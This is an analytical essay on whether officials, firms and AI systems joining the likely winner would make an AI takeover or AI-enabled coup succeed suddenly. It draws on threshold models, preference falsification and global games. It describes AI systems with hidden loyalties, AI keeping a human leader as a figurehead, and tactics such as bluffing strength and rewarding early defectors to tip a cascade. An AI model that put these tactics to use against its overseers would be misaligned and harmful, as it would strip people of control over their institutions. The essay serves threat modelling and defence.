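# Allegiance cascades in an AI takeover: whether institutions joining the likely winner would make success jump

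## How side-switching could decide a struggle for power

In an allegiance cascade, each party that switches sides in a struggle for power gives others a reason to switch too. In coups and revolutions, many of those who could affect the outcome hold back at first, then join whichever side they expect to win. The same could happen if AI systems, or people using them, tried to take control of a country or the world. The attackers might then need much less power at the outset than a direct comparison of forces suggests, and a small early lead could settle the outcome.

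Suppose that a few hours ago, a group inside the government of a large country began an attempt to seize power. The group has announced that it is in charge, which the elected leader denies, and AI systems it controls are running part of the army's communications. A few units have declared for one side or the other, but most commanders are still in barracks, phoning each other. Senior civil servants have not decided whose orders to carry out. The companies that operate the data centres and the power grid are waiting for legal advice. Thousands of AI systems in ministries and firms are still following the last instructions they received. *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, The Strategy Bridge's review of political scientist Naunihal Singh's book on military coups, describes soldiers in the same predicament during a coup. They can hardly tell whether it will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is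 extremely dangerous.

### Takeovers, coups and the parties to them

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over human affairs against the will of the people they are supposed to serve. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses AI systems to seize power illegitimately. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that the two threats are closely related. Most of the routes to a coup that they describe, such as AI systems with hidden loyalties spreading into the armed forces, would also work for AI systems acting for themselves.

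A human coup and an AI takeover can be hard to tell apart. In the online discussion of the report, one participant imagines AI systems that leave a human leader in place after a coup because he is useful in international politics. The leader believes he is in charge, but the systems are almost certain to prevail eventually. Officials deciding whether to obey would see a human coup, even if it was actually an AI takeover.

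In either case, the challenger is the side trying to seize power and the incumbent is the side that now holds it. Uncommitted parties are those that could help either side but have not yet chosen one: officials, soldiers, firms, foreign states, and AI systems that neither side fully controls. They can affect the result even by doing nothing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of the relevant AI systems if the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

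### The success curve

The success curve plots the challenger's chance of winning against the power it holds before anyone joins it. "Power" here combines troops, money, computing capacity, control of networks and anything else that helps a side win. Putting all of these on one scale is a large simplification, but it lets us ask precisely whether the curve climbs steadily or stays low and then rises sharply.

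Economists who study conflict usually start from a smooth curve. The standard formula goes back to Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking, the effort that people and firms spend on winning favours such as a monopoly or a subsidy:

p = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here p is the challenger's chance of winning, A is the challenger's power, B is the incumbent's, and m sets how strongly an advantage in power affects the odds. If the challenger has 40 units of power and the incumbent has 60, the challenger wins 40% of the time when m is 1, about 23% when m is 3, and less than 2% when m is 10. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation*, a 2025 paper that uses the formula, points out that only the ratio of the two sides' power matters, so doubling both leaves the odds unchanged. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya surveyed formulas of this type and found them in work on tournaments, sports and armed conflict.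 They also showed that several different sets of assumptions lead to the ratio version.

On such a curve, when the sides are equal, an extra 1% of power raises the challenger's chance of winning by about m/4 percentage points. With m at 3, that is three quarters of a point, too small to count as a jump. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that as m grows without limit the curve turns into a step, with no chance of victory below equal strength and certain victory above it. Frederick Lanchester's military equations, from the First World War, also produce a step, because in them the larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, always wins. So a success curve can jump without any defections if the fighting itself is decisive enough.

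Hirshleifer proposed a second smooth formula, in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' power. It suits struggles where information is poor and there are places of refuge, so that even a side that commits nothing keeps a small chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to model two states competing to build superintelligence. How steeply the odds rise with a lead depends on a parameter for technological uncertainty. When both states follow the same policy, a lead of 0.1 on the model's scale gives the leading state a 62% chance of winning if uncertainty is 0.2, and 73% if it is 0.1. As uncertainty approaches zero, the chance of winning with any lead, however small, approaches 100%.

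All of these formulas fix the two sides' power before the contest starts. So do some models of AI takeover. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), the players are one AI and "the human authorities". The humans either trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The game doesn't include a general who might join the AI or a second AI that might help stop it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, which models each state as a single actor although many people with their own aims make its decisions.

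### What changes when others can join

Uncommitted parties add their power to the side they join. If they join the side they expect to win, then the two sides' power, A and B, depends on what people believe about the outcome, and the smooth formula describes only the last stage of the struggle, after everyone has chosen a side.

In a made-up case, the challenger has 20 units of power, the incumbent has 25, and uncommitted parties hold another 55. With m = 3, the challenger wins about 34% of the time if the uncommitted parties stay out. If they all expect the incumbent to win and join it, the contest is 20 against 80 and the challenger's chance drops to 1.5%. If they all expect the challenger to win and join it, the contest is 75 against 25 and the challenger's chance rises to 96%. The challenger starts with the same power in all three cases. Whichever side the uncommitted parties expect to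 win, their joining it makes that outcome very likely.

Under the simplest rule, the institutions can all see the starting strengths, expect the side that is ahead to win, and join it. With the incumbent's strength still at 25, the challenger's chances are as follows.

| Challenger's starting power | Chance if nobody joins | Chance if all join the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 1.5% |
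| 24 | 47% | 3% |
| 26 | 53% | 97% |
| 30 | 63% | 98% |

Raising power from 24 to 26 increases the chance of success by six percentage points in the middle column and 94 in the last. The decisiveness of the fighting, m, is 3 throughout, so the larger jump comes entirely from institutions joining the likely winner.

It also comes from the convenient assumption that 55 units of uncommitted power move at the same signal. In reality, one official or firm might switch at the first sign of a lead, and another only when the struggle was clearly over. A party's threshold is how many others must have joined, or how likely victory must look, before that party joins. If thresholds vary, the switching may stop after a few defections, or each defection may prompt the next until nearly everyone has moved, a process that the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Timur Kuran have modelled. The tipping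 point, the level of support or strength past which a small increase sets off a large shift, is 25 in the table.

### Why one party's choice depends on another's

In a coordination game, each party does best by doing what it expects the others to do. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather sit together than sit alone at their favourite. They point out that the game has two stable outcomes, one at each shop, because neither friend would gain by switching shops alone. The friends' tastes don't determine which outcome they will reach. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* summarises Singh's case for seeing military coups as coordination games, with officers in the place of the friends.

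Economists draw a related distinction between strategic complements and strategic substitutes. Actions are complements if people want to do more when others do more, and substitutes if they want to do less. *Recitation 11 Notes*, a university handout, gives the example of playing sports with friends, which each person wants to do more when the others play more. Cleaning a shared kitchen is an example of substitutes, since a flatmate has less reason to clean when someone else is doing it. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985), which applied them to competing firms. One company's aggressive pricing may make aggressive pricing more or less profitable for a rival.

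In a struggle for power, people's decisions to take part can be complements or substitutes. Joining a coup is a complement, because an officer who joins with ten thousand others is safer than one who joins with ten. Resistance is partly a complement for the same reason, but it can also be a substitute, because a citizen who sees a large crowd already defending parliament may decide that the crowd can manage without one more person. Cascades need complements, and substitutes slow them down. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that the fear of punishment favours complements over substitutes. In his model the winners purge the losers, so undecided people hurry to pick a side instead of leaving the risk to others.

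People can act on each other's choices only if they know something about them, and private knowledge is often not enough. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. For example, every guest at a dull party may want to go home and suspect that the others do too, yet nobody wants to leave first. Then someone says loudly that it is getting late. The guests learn little about the time from this, but each sees the others hear it, and within minutes they leave.

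Davidson uses the same idea to explain how a minority can take over an army. If two thirds of the soldiers back the incumbent and this is common knowledge among them, a plotter with the remaining third loses. But if the soldiers are unsure of each other, a plotter with one tenth of the army can occupy the important buildings, frighten the senior commanders into silence and announce on the radio that the army is behind him. Soldiers who dislike him hear no objection and conclude that the others have accepted him. Davidson says they cannot easily check, because asking around would mark them as opponents of what may be the new government. Common knowledge can also protect an incumbent. In the theory presented in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), everyone knows that a regime that has survived earlier coup attempts is fairly strong, and officers may stay loyal however unhappy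 they become, because each expects the others to.

### Why the shape matters, and who can see it

On a smooth curve, each small gain in power slightly raises the challenger's chance of success. If the curve jumps, extra power barely helps until the challenger nears the tipping point, where a small gain greatly raises its chance of success. A challenger whose strength is growing therefore has good reason to wait. In the example, attacking at 24 would be close to hopeless, while attacking at 26 would be close to safe. But waiting is also risky, since the incumbent may discover the plan or grow stronger too. In Capozza's account, plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, which can be well before success is certain.

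The challenger's other option is to look stronger than it is. If a challenger with 24 units can pass for one with 26, the uncommitted parties bring it their 55, so it really does become stronger, and it wins 97% of the time. In military coups, Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook summarizes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already switched sides. It would work less well on people who chose sides by conviction, but War on the Rocks reports that most of the officers Singh asked said their politics had little to do with their decision. The incumbent can also try to look stronger, and a small, public show of loyalty at the right moment could stop a cascade before it started.

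The outcome can jump as the challenger's true strength changes, even if nobody can see the jump coming. In the example, the outcome jumps at 25. Suppose that the uncommitted parties know the incumbent's real strength on the day, but a forecaster knows beforehand only that it lies between 15 and 35, with every value equally likely. The forecaster should give a challenger with 24 units about a 46% chance of winning, and one with 26 about 55%. The forecast odds therefore rise gradually with the challenger's strength, although almost every actual contest ends in a rout for one side or the other.

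The challenger may know as little as the forecaster about where the tipping point lies. If so, it cannot wait until an attempt is safe, because it cannot tell when that is, and any attempt is a gamble at middling odds. This is both good and bad for the incumbent. Challengers that misjudge the tipping point will sometimes act too early and fail, which gives the incumbent warning, whereas one that knew exactly where it was would wait until it was almost sure to win.

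A smooth curve in a model can therefore mean that luck plays a large part in the struggle, or that the modeller does not know enough to predict the result. The curve in the race model of Roussel and colleagues is smooth for the second reason, since its steepness depends on how uncertain the technology is. Research on real coups gives some idea of how hard prediction is. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student study of 150 countries over four decades, reports that the conditions that raise the risk of a coup can be measured but its exact timing cannot. Predicting who wins a coup is a separate problem, which the study did not address. Hindsight makes that problem look easier than it is. After a cascade, nearly everybody is on the winner's side and the victory seems inevitable, but the same people would have joined the other side if the first few defections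 had gone the other way.

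## Threshold models: how one extra supporter can bring in everyone

Threshold models are the usual way to work out where the switching stops when parties have different thresholds. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, asked how large a riot becomes if each person joins only after a certain number of others have. In his account, people join once they think the benefits exceed the costs. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom he calls an instigator, will riot alone.

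The same reasoning applies beyond riots to strikes, voting, migration and walking out of a boring lecture. The economist Thomas Schelling built a similar model around the same time, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs, jaywalking and political revolutions among his applications.

### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. The riot grows one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

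If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

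Whether a crowd riots can depend on who happens to be in it. Suppose that thresholds in a city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and that each crowd consists of 100 residents chosen at random. Granovetter calculates that 37% of crowds will contain no instigator, and that another 14% will contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half of all crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, while another crowd drawn from the same residents might produce a large riot.

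Friendships also affect who joins. Suppose a man will join once half the crowd has, and he gives each friend's behaviour double weight. If 48 of the 100 people have joined, that alone is not enough to move him. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are already rioting, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins. In Granovetter's simulations, such ties usually prevented the all-out riot, because some people in the chain no longer perceived enough rioters to act. With most of the settings he tried, the most common result in the crowd with thresholds 0 to 99 was a single rioter. The crowd with the missing link changed much less, and rarely produced more than five to ten rioters.

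### The rule, and where it tips

Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. Then

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

If 60% have joined by step 2, the rioters at step 3 are all the people whose threshold is 60% or less. The process stops at an equilibrium, where the share rioting, r, equals F(r), the share of people whose threshold is r or less. Everyone whose threshold has been met is then already rioting, so no one else joins.

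On a graph of F against r, the equilibria lie where the curve meets the 45-degree line. A cascade that begins at zero stops where the curve first crosses the line from above. The curve is flatter than the line there, so the equilibrium is stable if people can leave as well as join. With a slope of 0.5, an accidental surplus of two percentage points shrinks to one at the next step, then to a half, and participation returns to the equilibrium. Where the curve crosses from below, its slope is greater than 1. With a slope of 1.5, a surplus of two points grows to three, then to four and a half, and the cascade continues to the next stable equilibrium.

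Few real crowds have thresholds in a neat sequence, so Granovetter also tried a normal distribution, or bell curve. He fixed the average threshold at 25 out of 100 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds are spread. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a spread of about 12.2. With even wider spreads, the number slowly falls towards 50.

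With a narrow spread, the curve crosses the line near zero, in the middle and near 100, and the cascade stops at the first crossing. A wider spread puts more people at the bottom of the range (at a spread of 12.2, about two in a hundred are instigators) and lifts the lower part of the curve until it just touches the line. If the spread widens slightly more, the low equilibrium disappears and the cascade continues until nearly everyone has joined. Granovetter could find no obvious sociological explanation for such a leap. The average person in the crowd is no angrier than before, and anyone looking for the cause of the riot would overlook such a small change.

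The model assumes that each person has just one threshold, which might not hold in a struggle for power. Granovetter mentions cautious people who might join a riot when half the crowd has, then leave when participation passes 90%, for fear that so large a riot will bring reprisals. Similarly, a foreign state might help a challenger that looks useful, then turn against it once it looks unstoppable. With enough participants like these, participation may swing back and forth and never settle.

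### Small errors and large crowds

In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, so someone with a threshold of 17 stays out when 16 others have joined and joins when 17 have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces this rule with a probability of joining that rises steeply around the threshold, so people sometimes join too early, hold back too long or drop out. On average, people acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time. The simulations used crowds of 100 with randomly drawn thresholds, based on Granovetter's critical values of 25 for the average and 12.2 for the standard deviation. With exact thresholds, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot failed to spread in the rest. With the errors, the crowds converged on full participation within 25 steps. Crowds of 1,000 needed about 10 steps.

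Individual mistakes made the group more predictable because a stalled cascade often needs just one or two people to move early, and in a large crowd somebody usually does. Macy and Evtushenko found that errors never stopped a cascade that would otherwise have succeeded. But in crowds with too few instigators, errors sometimes started a cascade that couldn't have happened if everyone had followed their threshold exactly, which made the outcome harder to predict. Errors therefore reduced the number of instigators needed to start a cascade, but there was still a tipping point.

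In groups of ten, however, results after 100 steps varied almost as much with errors as with exact thresholds. A power struggle may be closer to this case if a dozen commanders, ministries and companies hold most of the uncommitted power. It may also be too short for errors to make the outcome more consistent. The simulated crowds had dozens of rounds, and anyone who joined too early could withdraw unharmed, whereas an officer who declares for a coup too early may be arrested the same day.

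### Hidden preferences

Under a government that punishes dissent, people can see who is rioting but not who would like to. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) builds a theory on this to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even those with everything to lose. A CIA study in September 1977 found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he went into exile. In December 1978, aides of Ayatollah Khomeini, who was about to replace the Shah, were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini when his French visa ran out in April.

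Each person in Kuran's model has a private preference, x, which is the position he would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference, y, which is the position he takes openly. Both run from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. When the two differ, the person is engaging in preference falsification. He picks the public position that gives him the highest total of two payoffs:

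V = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the value of his reputation, meaning the rewards and punishments that follow from being known to hold position y. The more support a party already has, the more he gains in reputation by siding with it. N is the value of his integrity, which falls as y moves away from x because pretending is a psychological strain. The sum does not include how well either side would govern, because one person has almost no influence on who rules. He takes the result as given and considers only his own interests.

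People have different thresholds because some mind pretending more than others. Someone who loathes the government finds it very hard to praise it and will defect while the opposition is still small, whereas someone who likes it will hold out for longer. Kuran contrasts this with an earlier theory of Tullock's, in which integrity plays no part and people switch as soon as the other side offers greater rewards. As the Shah weakened, many of his supporters went over to Khomeini, but some stayed loyal at great risk even after he had fallen, which fits Kuran's theory better.

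Kuran also weights people by their influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote district, and a small but influential group can carry out a revolution. Weighting by influence suits a struggle over institutions better than a headcount does, although Kuran was writing about mass upheavals and excluded coups that merely replace one set of leaders with another.

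The theory explains why collapse can be sudden. In one of Kuran's imaginary societies, public opposition can settle at zero or at 80%, and the tipping point is 50%. If people expect less opposition than that, it falls back to zero. In a second society the tipping point is only 20%, and beyond it everyone joins the opposition. Kuran measures a society's "revolutionary potential" as the size of the shift that would follow, minus the size of the push needed to start it. That gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the first society and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the second. Before anything happens, everyone in both societies publicly supports the government, so an observer could not tell them apart.

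Discontent alone does not start the process. In another of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population privately backs the opposition's programme in full, yet nobody supports it publicly because nobody gains by going first. Something must change what people expect others to do, or what they risk by speaking out. Kuran argues that in France and Iran, the rulers had relaxed their repression. In Russia, the regiments that normally protected the Tsar were away at the front in early 1917, and their inexperienced replacements disintegrated when they met the crowds.

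Winning through a cascade leaves new rulers nervous, because they remember how fast their predecessors' support vanished and have good reason to suspect that some of their own supporters are pretending too. Kuran uses this to explain why revolutionary regimes so often persecute people who risked their lives for the revolution.

### Eastern Europe in 1989

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. People hid their dislike of communist rule, so everyone, themselves included, underestimated the chances of a successful uprising, and the governments looked invincible. According to Gimelstein's 2013 summary, Kuran points to several things that destroyed this impression. Under glasnost, the Soviet policy of openness, people voiced far more discontent, which lowered everyone's threshold for joining the opposition. Success in one country encouraged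 protesters in the next, and each revolution took less time than the one before. Small concessions, as in Czechoslovakia, led protesters to demand more. Communist officials gave way, and people who still supported the old order now felt pressure to hide their support.

On 9 October 1989, demonstrators in Leipzig faced massed security forces who had live ammunition and orders to suppress them. No group had organised the gathering, according to *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*. The Christian Science Monitor's *What's the tipping point for revolution?* reports that the leadership backed down and withdrew 8,000 police. Within a month, more than 300,000 people were marching in the city, and the Berlin Wall opened a few days later. The demonstrators' courage helped the protests grow, but so did the decision by a few people in command, which removed the main reason for everyone else to stay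 at home.

Speed may have protected the revolutions from outside interference. In a note to *Now out of Never*, Kuran suggests that if events had moved more slowly, Soviet conservatives might have had time to oust Mikhail Gorbachev and order the Red Army into action.

### Thresholds that appear only afterwards

The theory fits 1989 well, but it might fit any outcome. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until an uprising has happened, because until then people who pretend to support a regime look the same as people who are content with it. If the regime falls, a theorist can say that people had been pretending, and if it survives, that they were content or that the spark never came. Slee asks how the theory explains Nazi Germany, where no internal uprising succeeded.

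Private opinion under a dictatorship can be partly observed. The notes to *Now out of Never* cite opinion research from inside the communist states, including a Czechoslovak government bulletin that carried a warning in every issue telling pollsters not to show it even to their friends. A government that keeps such figures secret may know more about its own tipping point than its citizens do. But a poll on whether people like the regime would not show how many others each person needs to see in the street before joining them.

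Kurzman (2004), in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?*, doubts that people know their own thresholds. He argues that before 1978 it would have been meaningless to ask Iranians what they would do if the whole country seemed to be rising against the Shah. Their preferences also changed during the revolution. The liberal politician Mehdi Bazargan still favoured a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978, but by the end of October he had sided with Khomeini. Granovetter, by contrast, had assumed that people bring stable thresholds to a situation and only their behaviour changes. If Kurzman is right, the curve F shifts during the cascade, and an explanation by thresholds becomes what he calls "retroactive prediction", a claim that we would have expected the event if we had known certain facts.

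Kurzman agrees that people act on their guesses about what others will do. He cites surveys of a Dutch union movement, West German opponents of nuclear power and East German protesters in 1989, all of which found that people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to take part. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan said he spoke up once he was certain the people were not for the Shah. This evidence supports the mechanism but does not solve the forecasting problem.

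Granovetter described an attempt by David Dozier to forecast behavior with a threshold model, using data on when women in 23 Korean villages had adopted family planning. Dozier estimated from 18 villages how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many predictions close to perfect. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. Forecasting a coup this way would be even harder, because the forecaster would need a set of similar coups to learn from.

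Slee also questions the assumption that crowds offer safety. He points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there. Joining a large crowd is dangerous if the army is about to crush it, so a cautious person wants to know whether the movement will win. The number of supporters is one clue, and *Threshold models of social influence* (2009) notes that people infer a cause's likely success from how many others take part. For officials and firms choosing a side, it makes sense to define the threshold directly as a chance of victory.

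### A toy model of a power struggle

The following model is an invented illustration. Set the total power in a struggle at 1. The challenger's core, the power it holds before anyone joins it, is c. Uncommitted parties hold u, and the incumbent's core is whatever remains. The challenger's chance of winning, p, equals its final share of power, as in the ratio formula from the previous section with m = 1. Each uncommitted party joins the challenger if p is at or above its threshold, and otherwise joins the incumbent. If F(p) is the share of uncommitted power with thresholds at or below p, then

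p = c + u F(p)

This is Granovetter's equilibrium condition, with the challenger's core doing the work of the instigators.

Suppose the uncommitted parties hold 60% of all power and their thresholds are normally distributed around 0.5, so a typical party joins whichever side is more likely to win. The table gives the challenger's chance of winning for two spreads of thresholds. With the narrow spread, that chance can depend on initial expectations, so that case has two columns.

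| Challenger's core, c | Spread 0.1, expected to lose at first | Spread 0.1, expected to win at first | Spread 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 68% | 19% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.30 | 32% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.31 | 35% | 91% | 83% |
| 0.32 | 92% | 92% | 84% |

With a spread of 0.1, a challenger that everyone expects to lose attracts almost nobody until its core nears 0.31. As its core passes 0.312, its chance of winning jumps from about 37% to 91%. The incumbent's core is then only 0.088, so the challenger needs a core about three and a half times as large to overcome the expectation that it will lose. With a spread of 0.3, the chance of winning never jumps, but it still rises steeply in the middle of the curve, by about five percentage points for each extra point of core power.

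Once the uncommitted parties expect the challenger to win, they keep supporting it until its core, c, shrinks to about 0.088, well below the 0.312 needed to win them over. They then desert, and the challenger's chance of winning drops from about 63% to 9%. When c is between 0.088 and 0.312, either side can be the secure favourite. If both cores are 0.2, for example, the challenger wins either 20% or 80% of the time, depending only on what the uncommitted parties expect of each other.

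Inside that range, a modest bluff can set off a cascade. If a broadcast persuaded people that a challenger with a core of 0.30 had a 42% chance of winning instead of 32%, enough of them would join to raise its chance to 90%. The model assumes that everyone knows c and shares one estimate of p. In global games, where each party has private information about the two sides' strength, the result changes.

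The condition for a jump comes from the slope of the right-hand side of the equation, which is u times the density of thresholds at p, meaning how tightly thresholds crowd together there. If that product is below 1 everywhere, the curve meets the 45-degree line only once, and p rises smoothly with c. A jump requires

u × (peak density of thresholds) > 1

A jump occurs when the product of u, the share of power held by uncommitted parties, and the peak density of their thresholds exceeds 1. For a normal distribution, the peak density is about 0.4 divided by the spread. With u = 0.6, the product is 2.4 when the spread is 0.1 and 0.8 when it is 0.3, so a jump requires a spread below 0.24. With u = 0.2, even a spread of 0.1 gives a product of only 0.8, and the curve is smooth. A jump therefore requires uncommitted parties who hold much of the power and have similar thresholds. An incumbent could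 prevent a jump by securing firm commitments in advance, which lowers u, or by relying on institutions that would respond to different signals.

A wider spread of thresholds produced the leap in Granovetter's crowd because the instigators had to come from the crowd itself, which required some members to have lower thresholds than others. In a takeover, a wider spread prevents the leap. The challenger brings its own first movers, and if thresholds are close together, each group that joins makes victory look likely enough for the next to join.

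The result also depends on where the thresholds lie. If the typical party waits for a 70% chance of victory instead of 50%, with the spread still at 0.1, the challenger would need a core of 0.51 to set off the jump by strength alone. It can't have a core that large, because only 0.4 of the power lies outside the uncommitted parties. It could still win by changing expectations. With a core of 0.35, it would have to convince the uncommitted parties that its chance of victory was above about 74%, and their support would then raise its actual chance to 95%.

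A jump happens more easily when fighting is more decisive. With m = 3, moving one point of power between evenly matched sides shifts their chances of winning by about three points, so for thresholds centred on 0.5 the product to compare with 1 is three times as large. With a spread of 0.3, the product is 2.4, which is above 1, so success jumps instead of rising smoothly.

The analysis so far assumes that uncommitted power is spread among many small parties. Suppose instead that three institutions hold 0.2 each, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A challenger with a core of 0.29 attracts none of them. A challenger with a core of 0.30 attracts the first, which raises the challenger's chance of winning to 0.5. That brings in the second, which raises the chance to 0.7 and brings in the third, for a final chance of 0.9. If the second institution's threshold were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the cascade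 would stop after one defection, with the two sides level.

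## When nobody knows how strong the incumbent is

In a threshold model, the same facts can lead to either of two outcomes, as in the toy model when the two sides had equal cores. Global games are coordination games in which each player has slightly different private information about the true situation, and they usually allow only one outcome. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993 and found that even tiny errors in the players' private information can determine which outcome occurs.

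### Two investors

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) works through Carlsson and van Damme's original example. Two people each decide whether to invest in a project of value v. An investor receives v if the other person also invests and v − 1 if the other stays out. Someone who stays out receives nothing. If both people know v exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two stable outcomes: both invest, or neither does. If v is above 1, investing is worthwhile even alone, and if v is below 0, it is never worthwhile.

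Now suppose that each person sees v with a private error, typically about 0.1. Anyone whose estimate is below 0 stays out. Someone with an estimate slightly above 0 has to allow for the chance that the other person's estimate is negative, so anyone with an estimate below 0.15 should stay out too. The other person can work this out, which raises the threshold to 0.25, then to 0.31, and so on towards 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from 1. Anyone with an estimate above 1 invests, so it is safe to invest above 0.85, then above 0.75, then above 0.69. The two thresholds converge on 0.5, and the only rule left is to invest if your estimate is above 0.5.

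Smaller errors lead to the same cutoff. A person whose estimate is exactly 0.5 thinks the other is as likely to have a higher estimate as a lower one, so investing pays 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. The error matters because it keeps each person unsure of what the other has seen.

### The critical strength

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) applies this reasoning to bank runs, currency attacks and revolutions. Many small parties decide at the same time whether to join an attempt against the incumbent. The incumbent's strength, θ, is the share of them that must join for the attempt to succeed. An incumbent with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. In between, if everyone knows θ, everybody joining and nobody joining are both stable outcomes.

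Suppose that a party that joins gains b if the attempt succeeds and loses k if it fails, while a party that stays out gets nothing. If p is the chance of success, joining is worthwhile when

p × b ≥ (1 − p) × k, or p ≥ k/(b + k)

If failure costs three times what success pays, a party joins only if it thinks the attempt has at least a 75% chance.

Each party estimates the incumbent's strength, θ, with a small private error and joins if its estimate is below a cutoff. A party whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff knows roughly how strong the incumbent is, but it doesn't know how its estimate ranks among everyone else's, and every rank from lowest to highest is equally likely. Because the parties with lower estimates join, this party thinks the share joining is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

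Let θ* be the strength of the strongest incumbent that the attempt can bring down. If every turnout between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance that turnout reaches θ* is 1 − θ*. The party at the cutoff is undecided, so this chance must equal the minimum it requires:

1 − θ* = k/(b + k), which gives θ* = b/(b + k)

If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, θ* is 0.5, and the attempt succeeds against any incumbent that half the parties could topple. If the loss is three times the gain, θ* is 0.25. An incumbent that 30% of the parties could topple then survives, even if every party wants it gone.

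Morris and Shin point out that an officer can make the same choice as a perfect reasoner by estimating the incumbent's strength, treating every level of turnout as equally likely and picking the better option. He doesn't need to reason through an endless chain of "he thinks that I think", which real officers don't do. His belief about turnout is wrong when the incumbent is obviously weak or strong, but it still leads to the right decision. But laboratory experiments have given the theory only limited support.

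The challenger can raise θ* by increasing b, for example by promising ministries and contracts to those who join before the outcome is clear. A reward that latecomers can also claim doesn't raise θ*, because a party can wait and collect it without risk. The challenger can also raise θ* by threatening to punish those who stay out. If the penalty is s, joining a successful attempt is better than staying out by b + s, and θ* becomes (b + s)/(b + s + k). With b = 1 and k = 3, a penalty of 2 doubles θ* from 0.25 to 0.5. The incumbent can lower θ* by punishing failed plotters more harshly. If k rises from 3 to 9 and there is no penalty for staying out, θ* falls from 0.25 to 0.1. These promises and threats work only if the parties believe that the side making them will carry them out.

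The parties might try to solve the problem by telling each other what they know. Morris and Shin find that whether this works for the two investors depends on whether they have a reason to lie. If each would benefit from the other's investment even while staying out, each wants to sound keen to invest, and neither can fully trust the other. An officer who wants the government gone but would prefer that others take the risk is in the same position.

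### A step for the parties, a slope for the observer

The challenger's own power enters the calculation through people who will join whatever they see. Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, call them partisans. If they make up a share α of everyone who could join, and the others know this, then

θ* = α + (1 − α) × b/(b + k)

Suppose the incumbent has a strength of 0.5, and a party that joins the challenger loses three times as much if the challenger fails as it gains if the challenger succeeds. The challenger would need a core of 0.5 if the uncommitted parties were sure to stay out, and no core if they were sure to join. The global game gives a single answer in between, a core of one third. Success therefore jumps as the challenger's own power passes that point, because almost nobody joins just below it and nearly everyone joins just above it. Expectations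 no longer decide the result separately, because the payoffs and the two sides' strength determine those expectations.

For an observer who doesn't know the incumbent's exact strength, the odds still change smoothly, as they did for the forecaster in the first section. If the observer expects a strength of z, with a standard deviation of τ, the chance of success is Φ((θ* − z)/τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. With θ* at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the observer gives the challenger a 16% chance if z is 0.6, 50% if it is 0.5 and 84% if it is 0.4. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses this formula, with τ set to 1, to fit the model to data on real coups.

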